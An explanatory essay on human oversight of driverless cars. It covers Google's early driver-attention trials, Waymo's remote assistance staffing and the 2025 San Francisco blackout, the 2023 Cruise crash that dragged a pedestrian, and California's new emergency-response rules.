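Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes a trial in the autumn of 2012, when Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees who did not work on the project. The volunteers drove to the motorway, settled into one lane and switched the system on. They had promised in writing to watch the road the whole time, and they knew a camera was filming them. They found their commutes less tiring, and one woman said she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner. But one man turned round at 65 mph (105 km/h) to search the back seat for his laptop so that he could charge his phone.

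Waymo showed reporters some of the videos in 2017. According to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017), they were filmed in 2013 and show employees napping, putting on make-up and handling phones at up to 56 mph. John Krafcik, who became chief executive two years after the tests, said the company gave up on handover a couple of days after the nap. Two former engineers said that employees also kissed and climbed out of an open window while the car was moving, but a company spokesman disputed their account (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2017).

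Google based its argument on these tests and on other people's experiments. People trust a system soon after they see it work, so they stop watching and then need time to return to driving. Google cited a Virginia Tech study in which drivers took five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and an NHTSA study in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control. A car at 65 mph covers almost 500 metres in 17 seconds. Even after taking control, the driver may not know enough about the surrounding traffic to make the right decision. Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but suspected this would be about as hard as building a car that needed no driver.

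The Volvo experiments and the Ford crashes later supported the first part of this argument. However, the employees had the duties of a Level 2 driver, so their behaviour is weaker evidence against a Level 3 car that gives ten seconds' notice. The comparison of difficulty was a guess. Google also wanted to offer transport to people who cannot drive.

### The work that remains

In 2017 Waymo's minivans gave passengers two driving controls, buttons to start the ride and to make the car pull over. Most of the remaining human work happens outside the car. When a Waymo car cannot determine how to proceed, it sends a question to remote assistance staff. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that about 70 of them are on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. They give advice but do not steer. Only a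 separate team in the United States, which handles crashes and safety incidents, can move a stopped car remotely.

Waymo had more than 2,500 cars in December 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. That is roughly 36 cars for each assistant, or fewer if many were parked or charging. This ratio works only if few cars need help at once.

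Other employees collect cars that cannot continue, and managers decide when to suspend the service. Firefighters and police officers, who don't work for the company, also end up doing some of the work.

### Cruise: a woman under the car

After its crash, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024), a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the two reports' timelines. This account relies on all three documents.

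At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. On the far side of the junction, a woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She had crossed the Cruise's lane, but oncoming traffic forced her to stop in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise, and the Nissan's driver fled.

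| Seconds from the Cruise's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the woman at about 22 mph (35 km/h) |
| −0.78 | She landed in the Cruise's lane, 6.6 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise's system sent its first braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The Cruise hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The car stopped |
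| 1.83 | It began to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spun because her body was resisting the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected to the car's video and sound |
| 5.8 | The system detected abnormal wheel movement and began to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

Exponent and Koopman disagree about the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the woman only by braking at the moment she landed, and thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that a computer could have reacted that fast, but this one took half a second longer. He also objects that the car sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted she would be gone in time. About two seconds before the impact, the system began to lose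 track of her, although another car had just hit her a few feet away.

They agree about the second movement. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact "of some sort" and would have investigated before driving on.

### Why pulling over did harm

Cruise had programmed its cars to leave the traffic lane after many collisions and to stay where they were after others. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the choice depended on what the car had hit, how severe the collision seemed and which part of the car was hit. In this case the system should have registered a frontal impact and kept the car still.

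The system located the impact using the position at which it had last tracked the object. Just before the collision, the relevant lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The system therefore recorded a side impact and selected a pull-over manoeuvre. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map. The system therefore did not detect that the car had arrived, and the car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

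Pulling over normally reduces the risk that another vehicle will hit the stopped car. But it is safer than staying put only if nobody is under or close to the car, and the system was wrong about that. Koopman argues that a car should locate every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it, before it begins any such minimal risk manoeuvre after a collision.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. The failure was silent in the sense used for Level 2 cars, but there was no driver to correct it.

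Cruise recalled the software on 950 driverless systems and said that a car with the updated version would have stayed still. When it filed the recall report, it had updated only its supervised test cars, and it promised to update the driverless fleet before putting it back on the road. It estimated that the old version could cause a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average between one and ten such collisions over 100 million miles, a distance Waymo's cars had passed by the end of 2025.

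### What a person could have noticed

A person in the Cruise would have felt the wheel go over something. Noticing this is much easier than the task Uber gave its operator in Tempe, because even someone looking at a phone can feel a jolt. Koopman believes that an operator on board could have prevented the dragging, which is convincing. He also believes the operator might have slowed down earlier, when the woman became stuck in traffic, but only an operator who was watching could have done that.

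A Cruise employee later interviewed the remote staff. According to the notes, one had seen the woman land on the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another had seen the car "already pulling over to the side". The staff had connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had started moving less than two seconds after it.

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after such a collision. On a city street with a 25 mph limit, the wait might block a lane for a minute. On a motorway it would be more dangerous, so the same rule would not suit every road. Koopman suspects that public anger about earlier Cruise cars stranded in traffic encouraged the company to clear the road quickly.

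The staff were contractors in Arizona, and little of what they knew reached the company's incident team in San Francisco, which first rated the crash as minor, based partly on their description. At 3:45 a.m., six hours after the crash, an engineer told colleagues about the dragging. A bystander called the emergency services, but Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors had done so.

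On 24 October the state suspended Cruise's permit. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave two main reasons: the second movement had increased the risk of injury, and Cruise had not disclosed it at a meeting the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video at that meeting, but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. It also concluded that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. The lawyers did not interview the regulators, so they heard only one side. Cruise eventually closed its taxi business.

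### Waymo: a city without traffic lights

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The first traffic lights went dark around noon. Between then and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area, according to Waymo's (2026) filing with the state commission that regulates paid driverless rides.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from remote staff before it goes, and waits for their answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the driving software could usually handle the junctions. But at about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, answers came late, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. and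 resumed it the next day.

Using the state's definition, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help, almost two for each car. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The total includes some stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. It also counts a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first would not release the number, citing trade secrets.

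*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and a third held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked him to get the cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

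Waymo's explanation, a backlog of requests from 5 p.m. onwards, does not account for earlier problems. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car in the way and had to move it. The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without an effective response and Waymo acted only after a text message from the mayor.

### How a shared cause overwhelms the staff

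A few assistants can serve many cars if the cars need help at different times. But in a blackout, hundreds of cars have the same problem at once. The following example uses invented numbers to show the effect.

If a fleet has 600 cars and each requests help at random times, once an hour on average, the staff receive about 10 requests a minute. Twenty assistants who each need a minute per request can handle 20 a minute, twice the average. If the requests are independent, more than 20 arrive in only about one minute out of 600.

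Then the power fails, and every moving car asks for help once every 20 minutes. At first 30 requests arrive each minute, and the backlog grows. Cars that are waiting do not send new requests, so the backlog stops growing when the cars still driving produce 20 requests a minute. If *W* is the number of waiting cars,

(600 − *W*) / 20 = 20, so *W* = 200

A third of the fleet now stands still, and each car waits 200 / 20 = 10 minutes for its answer. Most of the backlog builds up quickly:

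| Time since the power failed | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 79 | 4 min |
| 20 min | 126 | 6 min |
| 30 min | 155 | 8 min |
| 60 min | 190 | 10 min |

If crowded junctions are harder to judge and each request takes two minutes to answer, the staff can handle only 10 requests a minute. The backlog then grows to 400 cars, and each waits 40 minutes. Either doubling the original staff or halving the number of requests would prevent the first backlog.

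The real queue may have behaved worse because some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival may clear a car that still cannot move because the one in front is waiting for its own answer. They would need to see the whole jam and start with the car that is blocking the others.

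The blackout also weakened the arrangements that might have relieved the queue. Waymo had started recalling cars at about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities. According to SFCTA, the county's transport planning authority, the company told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the emergency hotline.

### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests when its service was small, and said it was now adapting them to a larger fleet. Staff can mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. An internal alert now reports a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. The company also told the hearing that it had given hotline staff more training and set up a way to deal with the most important problems first.

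Both technical changes address the backlog in the example. Fewer questions from cars shorten the queue without any new staff, and an alert within minutes is useful because so much of the backlog forms early. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests surged. But when cars ask fewer questions, staff also check fewer of their decisions. Whether this makes junctions more dangerous depends on how often those checks used to prevent mistakes.

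Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began having trouble. The city's records partly support him, since a car was already obstructing firefighters in the early afternoon. But suspending rides alone would not have been enough. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, because the cars were still on the streets.

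Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, want companies to meet extra requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal. Cummings would require them to have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Koopman worries most about an earthquake, when thousands of stopped cars could block the roads that rescuers need.

At the March hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many cars there were for each remote assistant, or when it would have more capacity. Without these figures, the city cannot judge whether the changes are enough.

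### Advising a car and driving it from a distance

In remote assistance, a person responds to a query from the car, which drives itself. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a network connection while watching video. The two have different weaknesses, though regulators and journalists often discuss them together.

Delay matters much more in remote driving than in advising a stationary car, where half a second hardly matters. If the video takes half a second to reach the remote driver and the command to travel back, a car at 30 mph (48 km/h) covers 6.7 metres in that time, before adding the driver's reaction time. At 5 mph it covers about 1.1 metres. Remote driving is therefore easier to justify for moving a stopped car slowly to the kerb than for driving through traffic.

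Senator Markey's office (2026) published an inquiry into remote assistance on 31 March and reported that safety practices varied widely between companies. Waymo, which has staff in the Philippines, was the only large operator found to have assistants overseas, and the office considers the distance a safety risk. A signal in optical fibre takes at least a tenth of a second to travel the roughly 22,000 kilometres from San Francisco to the Philippines and back. That delay would seriously hinder someone steering a car remotely, but not someone answering a question. A longer connection also depends on more equipment, which is a concern in both cases.

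Neither kind of remote worker can see or feel what a person in the car would. In the Cruise crash, one wide-angle side camera showed the woman's legs while the car dragged her, but the 14-second video that the car sent the staff three minutes after the impact did not include the dragging.

Remote staff also have to switch between cars, and each request may come from a different street or city. Even the drivers in the Gothenburg experiment, who were already sitting in the car, took about 15 seconds to return to normal attention, and a remote assistant starts with no memory of the scene. If the car is standing somewhere safe, the assistant can take half a minute to study it. A remote driver who had to take control of a moving car would face the handover problem that Google wanted to avoid, with a worse view. Even with stationary cars, careful answers lengthen the queue when hundreds are waiting.

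In remote assistance, the car makes the final decision, so it can reject some bad advice but can also reject good advice. Smith raised the possibility that Waymo's cars had rejected all the staff's suggestions during the blackout. Waymo later blamed slow answers instead.

In a letter of the same date, Senator Markey's office urged NHTSA, the federal regulator, to look into these risks by investigating how companies use and qualify their remote staff. Markey did not determine which of the risks matters most.

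### Passengers and emergency crews

A passenger in a stopped driverless taxi may face a difficult decision about whether to get out. Waymo tells riders to stay seated with their belts on if the car cannot proceed, but lets them leave if they judge that best. A video, the app and a screen in the car explain how to get out, and support staff contact the rider when the software detects an interrupted trip. During the blackout this help could be slow. Transport Topics describes a passenger who tried for about three minutes to reach customer support from a stopped car. He worked in artificial intelligence and guessed that people crossing in front had confused the car. Most passengers would have even less idea whether the car was about to move, which they need to know before stepping out into a junction.

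Emergency crews have to do more. The San Francisco Fire Department's procedure for a driverless car that is in the way has several stages:

1. A firefighter walks up to the car and tries to direct it with hand signals.
2. If that fails, the firefighter contacts the company through a speaker and microphone on the outside of the car.
3. The company tries to move the car remotely.
4. If it cannot, it may release the controls, and the firefighter drives the car away.

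The last stage is a handover to someone who was never in the car and was busy with something else, such as a firefighter at a fire. This is safer than a takeover at speed because the car is stationary, but it interrupts the firefighter's work. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. This training can shorten the procedure, but it doesn't ensure that the company answers the phone.

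At the March hearing, city officials said moving broken-down taxis was not their job, and Waymo agreed that it relied too much on emergency crews. Smith argues that these crews are in effect subsidising the companies. The city wants every operator to write an emergency plan, expand it as its fleet grows, and rehearse it with local agencies.

California changed its rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026). California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says companies must respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and local officials can electronically order driverless cars out of an area. A company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous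 Trucks*. The rules also require access to manual controls and set standards for training and licensing remote staff. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

A 30-second limit would have been much better than a 53-minute call. But answering a call does not move a car, and a car stuck in gridlock cannot leave when ordered to. Both rules also work only if the company can still communicate with its fleet. If an earthquake or a longer power cut brought down the mobile networks, cars that depended on a remote answer would not receive one.

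Because of this dependence, Smith questions whether such cars are really at Level 4, where a car must reach safety without a driver. He thinks a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane until somebody answers, where a human driver would not. On that reading, it still relies on a person to take responsibility when it reaches its limits, although that person sits in an office and may have dozens of other cars to help.
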